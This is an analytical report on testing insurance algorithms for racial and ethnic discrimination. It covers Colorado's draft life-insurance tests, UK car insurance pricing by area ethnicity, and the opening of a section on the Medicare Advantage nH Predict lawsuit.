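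The result also depends on the insurer's overall approval rate. If the insurer approved 90% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants, the measured gap would again be 6.5 points. But with the original 100 and 2,000 applicants, the p-value would be about 0.04, because approval rates vary less from sample to sample when they are close to 100%. This insurer would have to investigate, although the one in the original example, with the same gap and number of applicants, would not.

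The American Academy of Actuaries objected that p-values depend on sample size, so big insurers will find even small differences significant and small insurers may miss real ones. The five-point threshold mostly solves this problem for big insurers, since a statistically significant gap still passes if it is below the threshold, but the draft has no comparable fix for small insurers. In later comments, the Academy (2024) questioned whether Colorado has enough life insurance applications to analyze each product and underwriting method reliably.

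The draft seems to make the tests cumulative, so that each year's test covers all applications since the insurer first used outside data. This might help small insurers by enlarging their samples, but several years of fair decisions could then hide discrimination by a new model.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes a better rule, equivalence testing. The insurer passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance, and fails only if the whole interval lies outside it. Any other result counts as "insufficient information". In the example with 100 applicants classed as Black, the interval runs from about −1 to 14 points, so the result would be "insufficient information" instead of a pass.

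Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the insurer, which controls the system and most of the evidence. It is also hard for small firms to pass, because it requires many applicants. An insurer that approved exactly 80% of each group would need about 580 applicants classed as Black, and twenty times as many classed as white, for an 80% chance of passing. Equivalence testing also doesn't correct the errors in estimated race. With enough applicants, the insurer whose true gap was seven points could still pass, because its measured gap would be reliably below five.

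### When errors make a gap look larger

The assumption that errors are unrelated to approval is probably wrong. BIFSG relies partly on neighbourhood, so it tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas and white people who live in mostly Black ones. If neighbourhood is also linked to approval, approval rates may differ more between the estimated groups than between the real ones.

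Xin and colleagues found this with car insurance. They matched the North Carolina voters to average monthly premiums for people of their age and gender in their ZIP code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters'. Misclassification alone should have shrunk the gap by about a third, to $1.71, much as in the approvals example. Instead, the gap measured with BIFSG was $3.42, almost 30% too large. It remained too large after the researchers controlled for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment.

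The effect may be weaker in life insurance. The premiums in this study varied only by ZIP code, age and gender, so location strongly affected both the prices and the estimates of race. But home ownership and credit scores also vary between neighbourhoods, and life insurers may use both. Errors in estimated race could therefore cause an insurer to either pass or fail the Colorado test, and nobody could tell whether they had without knowing some applicants' actual race. Xin and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could hold such information and link it to insurers' records without disclosing it to the insurers.

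### Comparing premiums

The premium test covers people to whom the insurer issued a policy. It uses linear regression, with the same five controls, to compare how much each group pays per $1,000 of face amount. The threshold for further testing is a 5% difference, and the p-value must again be below 0.05. If customers pay an average of $2.00 a year per $1,000, a 5% difference is 10 cents, or $50 a year on a $500,000 policy.

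The draft is not entirely clear about what the 5% refers to. Insurers check whether a group differs significantly from white policyholders, but then compare the group's premium with the average for all policies. Suppose white policyholders pay $1.90, Black policyholders pay $2.08 and the overall average is $2.00. Black policyholders pay 4% more than average, which would pass, but they pay 18 cents more than white policyholders, or 9% of the average, which would fail. Huang and Hooker interpret the threshold in the second way.

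They also argue that the usual p-values are wrong for this kind of test. A standard regression treats the difference between the actual price and the regression's estimate as random noise. But a pricing algorithm usually gives the same applicant the same price every time, so the differences arise because the regression simplifies the algorithm. They may be larger for some groups than for others. Huang and Hooker calculated the uncertainty correctly for quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Their figures ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times those from the usual formula, so an insurer could not simply add a safety margin in one direction.

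The controls also don't capture some differences between policies. The draft's "policy type" separates permanent insurance from term insurance, which lasts for a fixed period, and divides term policies only by length. The Academy pointed out that permanent policies can have guaranteed or non-guaranteed terms, and that they include both fully underwritten policies and "final expense" policies, which people buy to cover costs such as a funeral. If one group bought more of a product that costs more per $1,000 of coverage, the regression could show a gap even if everyone paid the same price for the same product.

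The approval and premium results also need to be read together. The approval test counts an applicant accepted at twice the normal price as an approval. The premium test leaves out anyone the insurer refuses, so refusing high-risk Black applicants instead of charging them more could make the premium gap look smaller. Neither test includes applicants who give up halfway through the application.

### When any change in a coefficient counts

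An insurer that finds a large enough gap must look for the variables behind it. It runs a regression that includes all its underwriting variables, traditional ones such as medical history and outside ones such as credit scores, then runs it again with the estimated race indicators added. If the coefficient of any outside variable changes, the draft treats that variable and any model that uses it as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must fix the problem.

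The idea behind this is sound. If a variable partly stands in for race, it will absorb some of race's effect when race is missing from the regression, and lose it when race is added. For a linear regression with one outside variable, home ownership, the change is easy to calculate:

change in the coefficient for renting = k × (share of renters classed as Black − share of owners classed as Black)

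Here k is the coefficient for being classed as Black in the second regression. Suppose 15% of renters and 5% of owners are classed as Black, and k is 2 cents per $1,000. The coefficient for renting then changes by 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 cents, perhaps from 20.2 cents to 20. The insurer would have to treat home ownership as unfairly discriminatory even though the coefficient changed by only 1%.

In real data the change will almost never be exactly zero, so nearly every outside variable would fail. The American Academy of Actuaries objected that adding a variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients, because the regression estimates them all jointly. In a logistic regression, they can change even if the new variable is unrelated to the other variables. The draft also ignores the direction of the change, so an outside variable that helped Black applicants could fail too, even though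 unfair discrimination under the law requires a negative outcome.

The test could also miss the clearest kind of proxy discrimination. Suppose an insurer charges renters 20 cents more per $1,000, for no actuarial reason, and its prices depend on nothing else. Black applicants are more likely to rent, so they pay more on average. The first regression will reproduce the prices perfectly, with a coefficient of 20 cents for renting. Adding race will not change that coefficient, because renting already accounts for all the differences in price, so the variable will pass.

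Both mistakes happen because the regression predicts the insurer's own decisions. When it includes everything the insurer used, coefficients change only if the regression does not accurately reproduce the insurer's model. A comparison based on claims or deaths would be more informative. The US Federal Trade Commission used one in 2007 to study credit-based scores in car insurance, with models that predicted the cost of claims. In such models, a change in a variable's coefficient suggests that some of its apparent ability to predict claims came from its association with race.

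Huang and Hooker would keep the comparison but count a variable as a proxy only if the change in its coefficient was statistically significant and at least 10% of the original value, a minimum they describe as a judgement. They tried this on the 34 Illinois insurers. With the usual formula for the standard error, none of the changes was significant, but that formula treats the two regressions as independent although both use the same prices. After they corrected it, the standard error fell by an average of 92%, the changes became significant for all 34 insurers, and 16 of them also exceeded the 10% minimum.

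The variable they tested was the average cost of claims in each ZIP code, a measure of risk that most people would consider a legitimate reason to charge more. It changed because claims are higher in areas with more minority residents. A 10% minimum would prevent trivial failures, but a regulator would still need other evidence to distinguish a proxy for race from a real risk factor that correlates with race.

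### Should the test control for health?

The five permitted controls do not include health, although it is one of the main things a life insurer considers. The American Academy of Actuaries asked the regulator to explain how it had chosen the controls, and thought health history would be an appropriate addition. If Black applicants in an insurer's pool are in worse health, the insurer may have a five-point gap that its credit data did not cause. It would then have to run the variable test, which includes health, but almost any outside variable will fail that test.

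The statute strongly supports the argument for controlling for health, because it says that nothing in it prohibits life insurers from using medical information with a direct relationship to mortality. However, the control could hide discrimination. The following figures are invented.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with diabetes | 10% | 20% |
| Approved, without diabetes | 90% | 90% |
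| Approved, with diabetes | 40% | 40% |
| Approved overall | 85% | 80% |

The overall gap is five points, so with enough applicants and accurate data on race, this insurer would have to investigate. If the regression controlled for diabetes, the gap would disappear, because the insurer treats Black and white people with diabetes alike.

Controlling for diabetes should remove the whole gap only if the insurer is right to refuse so many people with the disease. Suppose their death rates would justify approving 70% of them. The insurer would then approve 88% of white applicants and 86% of Black applicants, a gap of two points. The other three points of the actual five-point gap come from excessive caution about a disease that is more common among its Black applicants. The insurer reports a gap of five points without the control and zero with it, so neither figure matches the three points that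 losses can't explain.

A regulator could get closer to that figure by controlling for expected deaths instead of the insurer's own variables. It would not need to wait decades for new policyholders to die, because insurers already have mortality studies for common diseases. The Illinois car insurance data show how this might work. In ZIP codes where most residents were minorities, average premiums were 35.5% higher than elsewhere ($482 against $356 a year), but average claims costs were only 11.6% higher. After Huang and Hooker controlled for claims costs and for whether the area was in Chicago, all 34 insurers still charged more in minority areas, by $34 to $158 a year.

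That finding is also disputed. The insurance industry had objected to an earlier analysis of the same data because an area's average claims may not reflect the risks of each company's own customers, an objection that would apply to life insurance too. The quotes were also all for one type of driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit. Huang and Hooker present the results to illustrate their method, not to judge any insurer. They recommend that regulators say which risk factors are legitimate, and that auditors decide which factors to control for before looking at the data. Otherwise an insurer could keep adding controls until the gap disappeared.

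The test also depends on the quality of the health data. Medical records depend partly on who sees a doctor, as with the hospital risk score, and a commercial "health score" might contain credit or shopping data. Controlling for such a score would remove the effect the regulator wanted to find.

Better data would not settle the whole disagreement. Someone might argue that insurers should not charge people more for illness caused by poor housing and past discrimination, even if the price accurately reflects their risk. Colorado's legislature largely rejected that view when it protected insurers' use of medical information. A regulator that leaves health out of the test partly reopens the question, perhaps unintentionally.

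### The insurers' draft and the case for a fixed test

The American Council of Life Insurers, the life insurers' trade association, presented a proposal on "algorithmic accountability" at a meeting with the regulator in July 2022, according to Carlton Fields' *The Colorado Division of Insurance Continues to Navigate Life Insurer's Use*. In June 2024 it presented a full alternative to the testing draft. As Xin and colleagues describe it, the alternative lets insurers choose among several methods of estimating race and gives them more freedom in choosing controls and the outcomes to test. It also controls for the output of the insurer's model.

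The effect of that last change depends on which outcome is tested. Suppose a model gives a low score to 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants, and the insurer refuses everyone with a low score and approves everyone else. It then approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants. But it treats people with the same score alike, so a test of approvals that controls for the score will show no gap. Such a test could detect underwriters unfairly overruling the model, but it would miss unfairness in the model's scores.

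Controlling for the score would make much more sense if insurers tested deaths instead of approvals, because the regression would then test calibration, meaning whether Black and white people with the same score die at the same rate. The American Academy of Actuaries asked the regulator to clarify what "model outcome" meant in the insurers' draft, noting that the outcome might already include the control variables. The Academy welcomed the draft's flexibility, including the option to estimate race by several methods and report a range of results.

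Consumer groups supported the 2021 law because it would make insurers responsible for the effects of their data. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2021), a supporter said that insurers would "have to prove" that their pricing did not discriminate unfairly. Consumer Reports' *CR memo in support of Colorado bill that would prevent unfair discrimination* also focused on data and algorithms that result in discrimination, whatever the insurer intended. Both statements came two years before the draft test existed, but their reasoning favours a prescribed test. An insurer that chooses its own controls and thresholds can prove very little, especially since the statute makes its reports to the regulator confidential. The public would see at most combined or anonymised figures.

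A fixed test also lets the regulator compare insurers, which is difficult when each one measures something different. These advantages depend on the test being good. Under the 2023 draft, every insurer would make the same mistakes, and some would have to drop useful variables because a coefficient moved by 1%.

In its 2023 comments, the Academy suggested a sensible compromise: insurers could depart from the prescribed method if the commissioner approves. The regulator could set the same outcomes, legitimate controls and tolerance for every insurer, while allowing better ways of estimating race as researchers develop them. New York has given insurers more freedom. Its financial regulator's July 2024 guidance encourages quantitative assessments but does not require any particular statistical method.

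### Governance rules without a test

Colorado has made more progress with rules on how insurers manage their models. Regulation 10-1-1, which took effect for life insurers in November 2023, requires board oversight, an inventory of outside data and models, complaint procedures, and an annual report to the regulator. An amended version, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*, extended these duties to car and health insurers from 15 October 2025.

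The amendment also changed the testing requirement. The original regulation required insurers to describe any testing they had done to detect unfair discrimination. The amended version requires them to describe quantitative testing "pursuant to requirements established by the Division", but the Division has not yet established any. The duty to remedy discrimination now also refers to discrimination that an insurer detects through the Division's testing requirements. Read literally, these provisions have little effect until the Division adopts a test, although the statute's ban on unfair discrimination still applies.

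The regulator has repeatedly postponed the requirement that insurers describe their testing. Bulletin B-10.004 first waived it in October 2024, after life insurers asked how they could report on tests that the regulator had not yet defined. A year later, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended the waiver to the reports due in December 2025, but required later reports to describe the testing. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the regulator reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026 and waived the requirement for life, car and health insurers until it adopts testing rules for their line of business.

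It is unclear whether the 2023 draft will become one of those rules. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reported no update to the draft in the two years since its release and said it was uncertain whether the regulator still intended to prescribe BIFSG. In the same month, Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) cited both the regulator's draft and the insurers' alternative. Colorado does not appear to have adopted either as of early December 2026. Life insurers there must tell the regulator who is responsible for their models but do not have to report whether they refuse Black applicants more often than white ones.

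## Car insurance prices and ethnicity in the United Kingdom

Citizens Advice, a British charity that gives free advice on debt and consumer problems, reported in *Discriminatory pricing* (2022) that people of colour seemed to be paying about £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. British insurers don't record their customers' ethnicity, so the charity had to get its evidence from other sources.

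Some of the evidence came from the detailed budgets that people give Citizens Advice when they ask for help with debt. In 2021, 18,000 of these people reported a car insurance cost, and the £250 gap between people of colour and white people remained after researchers controlled for age, gender and income. *Discriminatory Pricing* (Hann, Lynn and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with clients from 2022 and estimated that people of colour paid an average of £864 a year and white people £616. Black clients paid the most, at £910. However, these clients were in debt, with an average income just under £18,000, and the analysis did not account for their cars, their claims or where they lived. The variables it included explained only about a fifth of the variation in what clients paid.

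The charity also commissioned a consultancy to request quotes 649 times, posing as six invented customers at eight postcodes. Most details, such as the car, the job and the lack of past claims, stayed the same. In postcodes where more than half the residents were people of colour, quotes were at least £280 a year higher than in mainly white ones. *Ethnicity penalty adds £280 to car insurance costs* describes two postcodes in Bristol, less than two miles apart. One was 87% white. In the other, 44% of residents were Black and 18% were South Asian, and the average quote was over £280 higher even though crime was lower.

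The invented customers' names made no statistically significant difference to the price. Everyone in a high-premium postcode pays more, including white residents, who make up nearly a third of the people in these areas by Citizens Advice's count. But about 26% of people of colour in England live in these areas, compared with 2% of white people. From these figures, the charity estimated that people of colour could be paying an extra £213 million a year.

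That total depends on eight postcodes being representative of England. The charity also said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not explain the difference in quotes, but eight postcodes are too few to separate the effects of those factors from that of ethnic make-up.

### The insurers' reply

Insurers responded that prices reflect risk. Their trade body said ethnicity is not among the many factors they use and that the charity had called its own research exploratory, according to Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'*. Two people of different ethnicities who share a postcode and every other rating factor pay the same premium.

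At a July 2025 hearing recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), a member of parliament asked why postcodes matter so much. Alistair Hargreaves of Admiral said that cities have more pedestrians and cyclists, and that compensating people with serious injuries is a big part of what car insurance costs. Jon Walker of AXA said "We follow the data" and denied that stereotypes about places play any part.

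Critics of the charity emphasised the result on names. Researchers often test employers for racial bias by sending out identical CVs under different names, and the Adam Smith Institute's *Things that are not quite as they are said to be* argues that by this standard the study found no ethnic bias. The argument is sound for direct discrimination, which means treating someone differently because of their ethnicity. British law also covers indirect discrimination, but changing the name on a form can't test for that. Hann and colleagues explain that a policy that applies to everyone but leaves a protected group worse off is unlawful unless it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

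### What the regulator found

The FCA could see what insurers charged and what they expected each customer to cost. In December 2025 it published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a study by its staff members Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. The study covered 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024, using data from insurers with 57% of the market. The researchers did not know each customer's ethnicity, so they used the 2021 census to find the share of minority ethnic residents in the customer's local area, which typically has 1,000 to 3,000 people.

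Premiums were much higher in areas with more minority residents, but so were expected claims. Little of the difference in premiums remained after the researchers used a regression to control for expected claims cost, age group, policy type, insurer and whether the area was urban.

| Area | Minority ethnic residents | Average premium | Difference left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
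| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Without the adjustments, the difference for Luton was almost £300. The remaining £28 might reflect overheads, or extra caution where insurers have little data.

The study's regression results suggest a larger remainder. The *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity* report a coefficient of 0.178 on an area's minority share. The regression predicts the logarithm of the premium, so at Luton's minority share of 43%, the coefficient implies a premium about 8%, or roughly £46, higher than in an all-white area. Barakov and colleagues do not explain why this differs from £28, but both amounts are small compared with £300.

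A more serious problem is that "expected claims cost" comes from the insurers' own models. If a model overestimated the risk in Luton, controlling for its estimate would hide the mistake, as controlling for a model's score would in the life insurers' proposal for Colorado. The researchers compared expected costs with the claims insurers had paid. The average difference between the two, in pounds, was roughly constant across nine tenths of areas, which is reassuring. They could not repeat the regression with actual claims because 53% of the values were missing or zero. Most drivers make no claim in a given year, but some of the zeros were probably claims that insurers had not yet settled or had failed to report.

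In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Reynolds gave the view of the FCA's director of competition that risk overwhelmingly explains the price differences, so the way to reduce them is to reduce the cost of claims. A government taskforce on motor insurance took a similar view. According to Financial Institutions News, it noted that the FCA could limit the factors insurers use or make them publish their pricing models, but that the FCA did not necessarily expect these measures to lower premiums.

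Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026) summarises a letter that Citizens Advice sent to parliament in July 2026. The charity now accepts that risk largely explains the price differences. It was disappointed that nobody had acted to help people facing high prices, for instance through the vouchers it had proposed for low-income drivers. It also worried that AI and more personalised pricing would widen the differences.

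### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

By this point the two sides mostly agreed on the facts about areas but still disagreed about whether the prices were fair. Actuaries traditionally call a premium fair if it equals the customer's expected cost. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, their professional body in Britain, defended this idea in its June 2026 *IFoA response to House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee*. Risk-based prices reward people who reduce their risk, and competition pushes insurers towards such prices. Charging the same to people with different risks makes careful or lucky customers pay for others.

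In all insurance, the lucky pay for the unlucky, because nobody knows who will crash. Supporters of solidarity want to share some predictable costs as well, especially those that people can't do much about. Fair By Design's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) reports that low-income households can pay over £300 a year extra for car insurance, and almost £400 if they also pay monthly. One member of the campaign's panel, with experience of these costs, called lower prices for such people a matter of justice, not charity. On this view, a driver who can't afford to move out of an area where insurance is expensive should not bear the whole extra cost.

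Both sides allow exceptions to their principles. The actuaries accept that customers find prices based on choices, such as smoking, fairer than prices based on circumstances. They suspect that paying monthly predicts claims mainly because it is a sign that someone is short of money, and suggest that regulators look at it. The law already imposes some solidarity. Since December 2012, insurers have had to charge men and women the same price, even though young men have more serious accidents than young women.

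The actuaries prefer targeted schemes to general limits on pricing. Their example is Flood Re, through which home insurers jointly subsidise cover for houses at high risk of flooding. A scheme like this leaves most prices alone and makes the subsidy visible, but someone has to decide who qualifies. This is fairly easy for flooding, but a scheme for expensive postcodes would also subsidise rich residents, and one for low earners would require income checks.

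Some pricing practices are hard to defend on either principle. One is basing prices on how likely a customer is to renew or haggle, since a customer who never haggles is no more likely to crash. The consumer group Which? told parliament in July 2026 that the law should stop insurers from doing this, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Which? on consumer finance oral evidence follow-up* (2026).

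### Four prices for the same drivers

An insurer may discriminate by ethnicity even if it never sees a customer's ethnicity. The actuarial researchers Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich showed why in a 2022 paper. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits them with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination in insurance pricing. They restated their three formulas in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022). In the formulas, Y is the cost of a customer's claims, X is the information the insurer may use, such as a postcode, and D is the customer's protected group.

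The best-estimate price uses everything, including the group:

μ(x, d) = E(Y | X = x, D = d)

The price that ignores the group is the average cost of everyone with the same permitted information:

μ(x) = E(Y | X = x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(D = d | X = x), summed over the groups

The discrimination-free price also averages over the groups, but gives them the same weights for every customer:

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(D = d), summed over the groups

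The usual choice for P* is each group's share of all customers. The last two formulas differ only in the weights they give each group. When an insurer ignores ethnicity, the weights depend on the postcode, so the price reflects who tends to live there.

Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of drivers in postcodes P and Q. Group 2 makes up 80% of the drivers in P and 20% of those in Q. In P, expected costs are £500 for group 1 and £700 for group 2. In Q, they are £400 and £600. The figures are invented, and there is no published evidence that ethnic groups in Britain differ in this way within a postcode.

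If the insurer ignores the group, the price in P is 0.2 × £500 + 0.8 × £700 = £660. The discrimination-free price is 0.5 × £500 + 0.5 × £700 = £600. The table also includes demographic parity, which here means charging everyone the overall average.

| | Best estimate (expected cost) | Group ignored | Discrimination-free | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 in P | £500 | £660 | £600 | £550 |
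| Group 2 in P | £700 | £660 | £600 | £550 |
| Group 1 in Q | £400 | £440 | £500 | £550 |
| Group 2 in Q | £600 | £440 | £500 | £550 |
| Average, group 1 | £420 | £484 | £520 | £550 |
| Average, group 2 | £680 | £616 | £580 | £550 |
| Gap between groups | £260 | £132 | £60 | £0 |

Living in P instead of Q adds £100 to a driver's expected cost, whichever group the driver belongs to. But an insurer that ignores the group charges £220 more in P. The extra £120 is proxy discrimination, since it arises because an address in P is evidence that the driver belongs to group 2.

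The problem grows as insurers collect more data. If the model also used customers' shopping habits and previous addresses, it could in effect infer their group more accurately. The weights in the second formula would move towards 0 and 1, and the gap would rise from £132 towards the best estimate's £260. Ignoring ethnicity therefore narrows the gap less with a modern machine learning model than it did when insurers used a handful of variables.

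### Who pays for whom

Neither group subsidises the other under the best-estimate price. To charge that price, the insurer would have to know every customer's ethnicity and use it to set premiums, which is illegal in Britain.

Ignoring the group requires no data on ethnicity, but it creates a subsidy within each postcode. A group 1 driver in P pays £160 more than their expected cost, which takes £40 off the price for each of four group 2 drivers. Averaged over both postcodes, group 1 drivers pay £64 above cost. The price matches costs only for each postcode as a whole, so an actuary who defends it by saying that each person pays for their own risk is not quite right.

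Under the discrimination-free price, every group 1 driver pays £100 above expected cost and every group 2 driver £100 below it. Drivers in Q also subsidise drivers in P, each paying £60 more than their postcode's average cost, while each driver in P pays £60 less. Compared with a price that ignores the group, this price is lower for group 1 drivers in P, who were the most overcharged, and higher for group 2 drivers in Q. This might frustrate a regulator trying to help group 2.

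Demographic parity goes further, requiring the groups' average prices to match. Under it, Group 1 pays £130 per driver above cost, and Q pays £110 per driver towards P. An insurer can charge a flat price without data on ethnicity, but one that still wanted to charge more for fast cars or past accidents would need that data to check that the averages matched.

To calculate the discrimination-free price, an insurer must know the ethnicity of enough past customers to estimate what each group costs in each postcode. It needn't ask new customers about their ethnicity, because the final price depends only on permitted information. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries objects that collecting and using ethnicity data would raise practical, legal and ethical problems.

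Researchers have reduced the difficulty somewhat. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* presents a network that can learn from data in which only some customers have disclosed their group. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) uses answers with random errors added for privacy. If the insurer knows the probability that each recorded answer is wrong, it can correct its averages without knowing any customer's ethnicity for certain. Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses, as Colorado proposed, would be riskier here because the estimates would rely on the same postcodes that are under examination.

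The discrimination-free price can also fail to cover an insurer's costs. In the example, all four methods raise an average of £550 because group 2 costs £200 more in both postcodes. If group 2's expected cost in P were £800, the average cost would be £590, but the discrimination-free prices would be £650 in P and £500 in Q, an average of £575. To cover its costs exactly, the insurer could add £15 to every premium or give group 2 a weight of 56% instead of 50%.

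### The £60 that remains

The two groups still pay different average premiums under the discrimination-free price, because group 2 drivers more often live in P, where driving costs insurers more. Lindholm and colleagues regard this difference as separate from proxy discrimination. Their paper *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example of a price that is free of proxy discrimination but fails the three most popular tests of group fairness.

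Whether the £60 is acceptable depends partly on why group 2 lives in P. If landlords in Q used to turn away group 2 families, the higher premium is a distant result of that treatment. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* describes the discrimination-free price as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of a protected trait. That description seems too strong if the trait affects where people live. The paper also mentions later work that separates the routes by which ethnicity could affect a premium. An insurer could then remove the effect of past housing discrimination while keeping, say, the effect of annual mileage. Someone would still have to decide which routes are unfair, and the insurer would need a convincing causal account of why people live where they do.

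Intermediate prices are also possible, and *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) treats fairness as a continuum. For example, a price halfway between the discrimination-free price and a flat price would be £575 in P and £525 in Q, which would make the gap between the groups £30.

### Why the British data cannot settle it

Suppose the FCA studied the example insurer while its pricing ignored the group. Premiums would be £660 in P and £440 in Q, and expected and actual claims would average exactly the same amounts. The FCA would find no unexplained difference, yet the discrimination-free price would remove £72 of the £132 gap between the groups.

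Suppose instead that ethnicity makes no difference within a postcode, so that everyone in P costs £660 and everyone in Q costs £440. The premiums, average claims and £132 gap would be the same as before, but there would be no proxy discrimination, because the whole gap would come from differences between the postcodes. Nobody could distinguish these two situations using only data on premiums, claims and the ethnic make-up of areas. They would also need to know what people of different ethnic groups cost within the same postcode, which Barakov and colleagues could not observe.

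The FCA's work makes it much less likely that insurers are adding hundreds of pounds to premiums in minority areas for no reason related to cost, which was a natural reading of the charity's findings. To go further, the FCA would need the ethnicity of a sample of policyholders, linked to their claims. A few hundred thousand people might be enough, and a trusted third party could hold the data, as Xin and colleagues suggested.

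### Would a fairer price collapse?

The standard objection to any price that departs from expected cost is adverse selection, where an insurer attracts the customers it undercharges and loses those it overcharges. The objection is strong against a single insurer. If one company charged the discrimination-free prices while its rivals charged £660 in P and £440 in Q, drivers in P would switch to it for £600, drivers in Q would leave, and it would lose £60 on nearly every policy.

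It is much weaker if every insurer must follow the same rule. No rival could then undercut the £500 price in Q by charging for location in the old way, and drivers can't easily go without cover, because the law requires it. The ban on pricing by sex suggests a market can survive such a rule.

Some drivers would still respond to the new prices. Suppose each postcode has 1,000 insured drivers, and that 50 in Q give up their cars while 50 in P who were not insured before buy cover. If these drivers are typical of their postcodes, the insurer loses £60 on each of 1,050 policies in P and gains £60 on each of 950 in Q, leaving a shortfall of £6,000, or £3 per policy.

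A larger worry is that insurers would avoid customers in P, since they would lose money on each one. They could advertise less there, demand more documents or answer the phone slowly. A regulator would have to watch for this, or make insurers with many customers in Q compensate those with many in P.

### People missing from the figures

Average premiums include only people who buy cover. Suppose half of a group gets quotes of £500 and half gets quotes of £900, so the average quote is £700. If half of those quoted £900 don't buy insurance, the average premium paid falls to £633. The gap between this group and others appears to shrink because some people have gone without insurance.

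In a 2023 poll of 6,000 adults, Hann and colleagues found that people of colour were three times as likely as white people to have cancelled their car insurance in the previous year. Citizens Advice's *Popping the Bonnet* reports that the share of the charity's advisers who had seen clients cancel rose from 5% in 2022 to more than half in 2023. The FCA researchers dropped cancelled policies from their data, which is reasonable for a study of prices but removes many of the people whom high prices hurt most. Their sample also implies that 12.4% of policyholders came from minority ethnic backgrounds, compared with 18.3% of the population. Lower car ownership and unaffordable quotes may each explain some of that shortfall.

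### When claims records reflect past treatment

All four prices rely on claims records, which show what insurers paid rather than what customers lost. Suppose insurers wrongly refused a tenth of valid claims by value in postcode P. The recorded average cost there would fall from £660 to £594, and a model trained on those records would lower the premium by the same amount. When pricing ignores group, the gap between the groups would shrink from £132 to about £92. This would look like progress to anyone tracking only prices, but the £66 drivers in P saved on premiums would be offset by a £66 reduction in claim payments. The FCA researchers could not check for this because they had no data on how insurers handled claims.

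Records can also exaggerate a group's risk. Motoring convictions depend on where the police patrol as well as on how people drive. A model learns how well convictions predict claims on average, so it may overcharge drivers in heavily policed areas, where a conviction is weaker evidence of risky driving. Reynolds mentions that insurers may use convictions in pricing but leave them out of their expected claims costs, so convictions could account for part of the unexplained £28 in Luton.

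Even accurate records may describe risks that past decisions created. If a council neglected the junctions in P for thirty years, residents of P really do have more crashes. Insurers would charge them for those crashes under actuarial fairness and spread the cost among all policyholders under solidarity, but the crashes would continue until someone rebuilt the junctions.

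## Medicare coverage denials and what overturned appeals show

The FCA's study of car insurance had no data on how insurers handled claims. Refusals by American health insurers are better documented, because patients can appeal and insurers report the results. Critics of one AI tool have used appeal results to argue that it is wrong 90% of the time.

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. By 2023, just over half of those eligible had chosen Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the cover. The government pays these insurers a largely fixed amount per member, so they usually keep more if they pay for less care. One way to limit spending is prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve treatment before it starts. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*,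 reports that Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023, almost two per member. Traditional Medicare made fewer than 400,000, about one per hundred people.

The tool, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate the length of stay and a discharge date. Its developer, naviHealth, is part of Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the hospital risk score. Denials include both refusing to cover this kind of care in advance and approving it but then stopping payment while the patient is still in the facility.

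### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of UnitedHealth Group, paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying more days there were not medically necessary. His appeals failed. The complaint says his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. His estate and other patients or their families are suing in a federal court in Minnesota and want to represent everyone in the same position.

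UnitedHealth Group filed its latest reply, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), in September. The company admits the dates of Lokken's coverage but denies nearly every allegation that matters to the case.

| Issue | Plaintiffs allege | Company answers | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The tool's forecast overrides patients' doctors | Physicians decide, and the tool only helps to plan care | The policies said clinical staff and physicians would decide |
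| Pressure on staff | Staff must keep stays within 1% of the forecast | Denied | Press reports of internal documents, but no court finding |
| Wrong denials | The tool has a "90% error rate" | Denied, and the figure seems to describe the whole market | Independent reviewers can overturn denials, and sometimes do |
| Number of denials | The tool caused a large increase | Denied | A Senate investigation found that the denial rate for this care more than doubled after the company adopted the tool |

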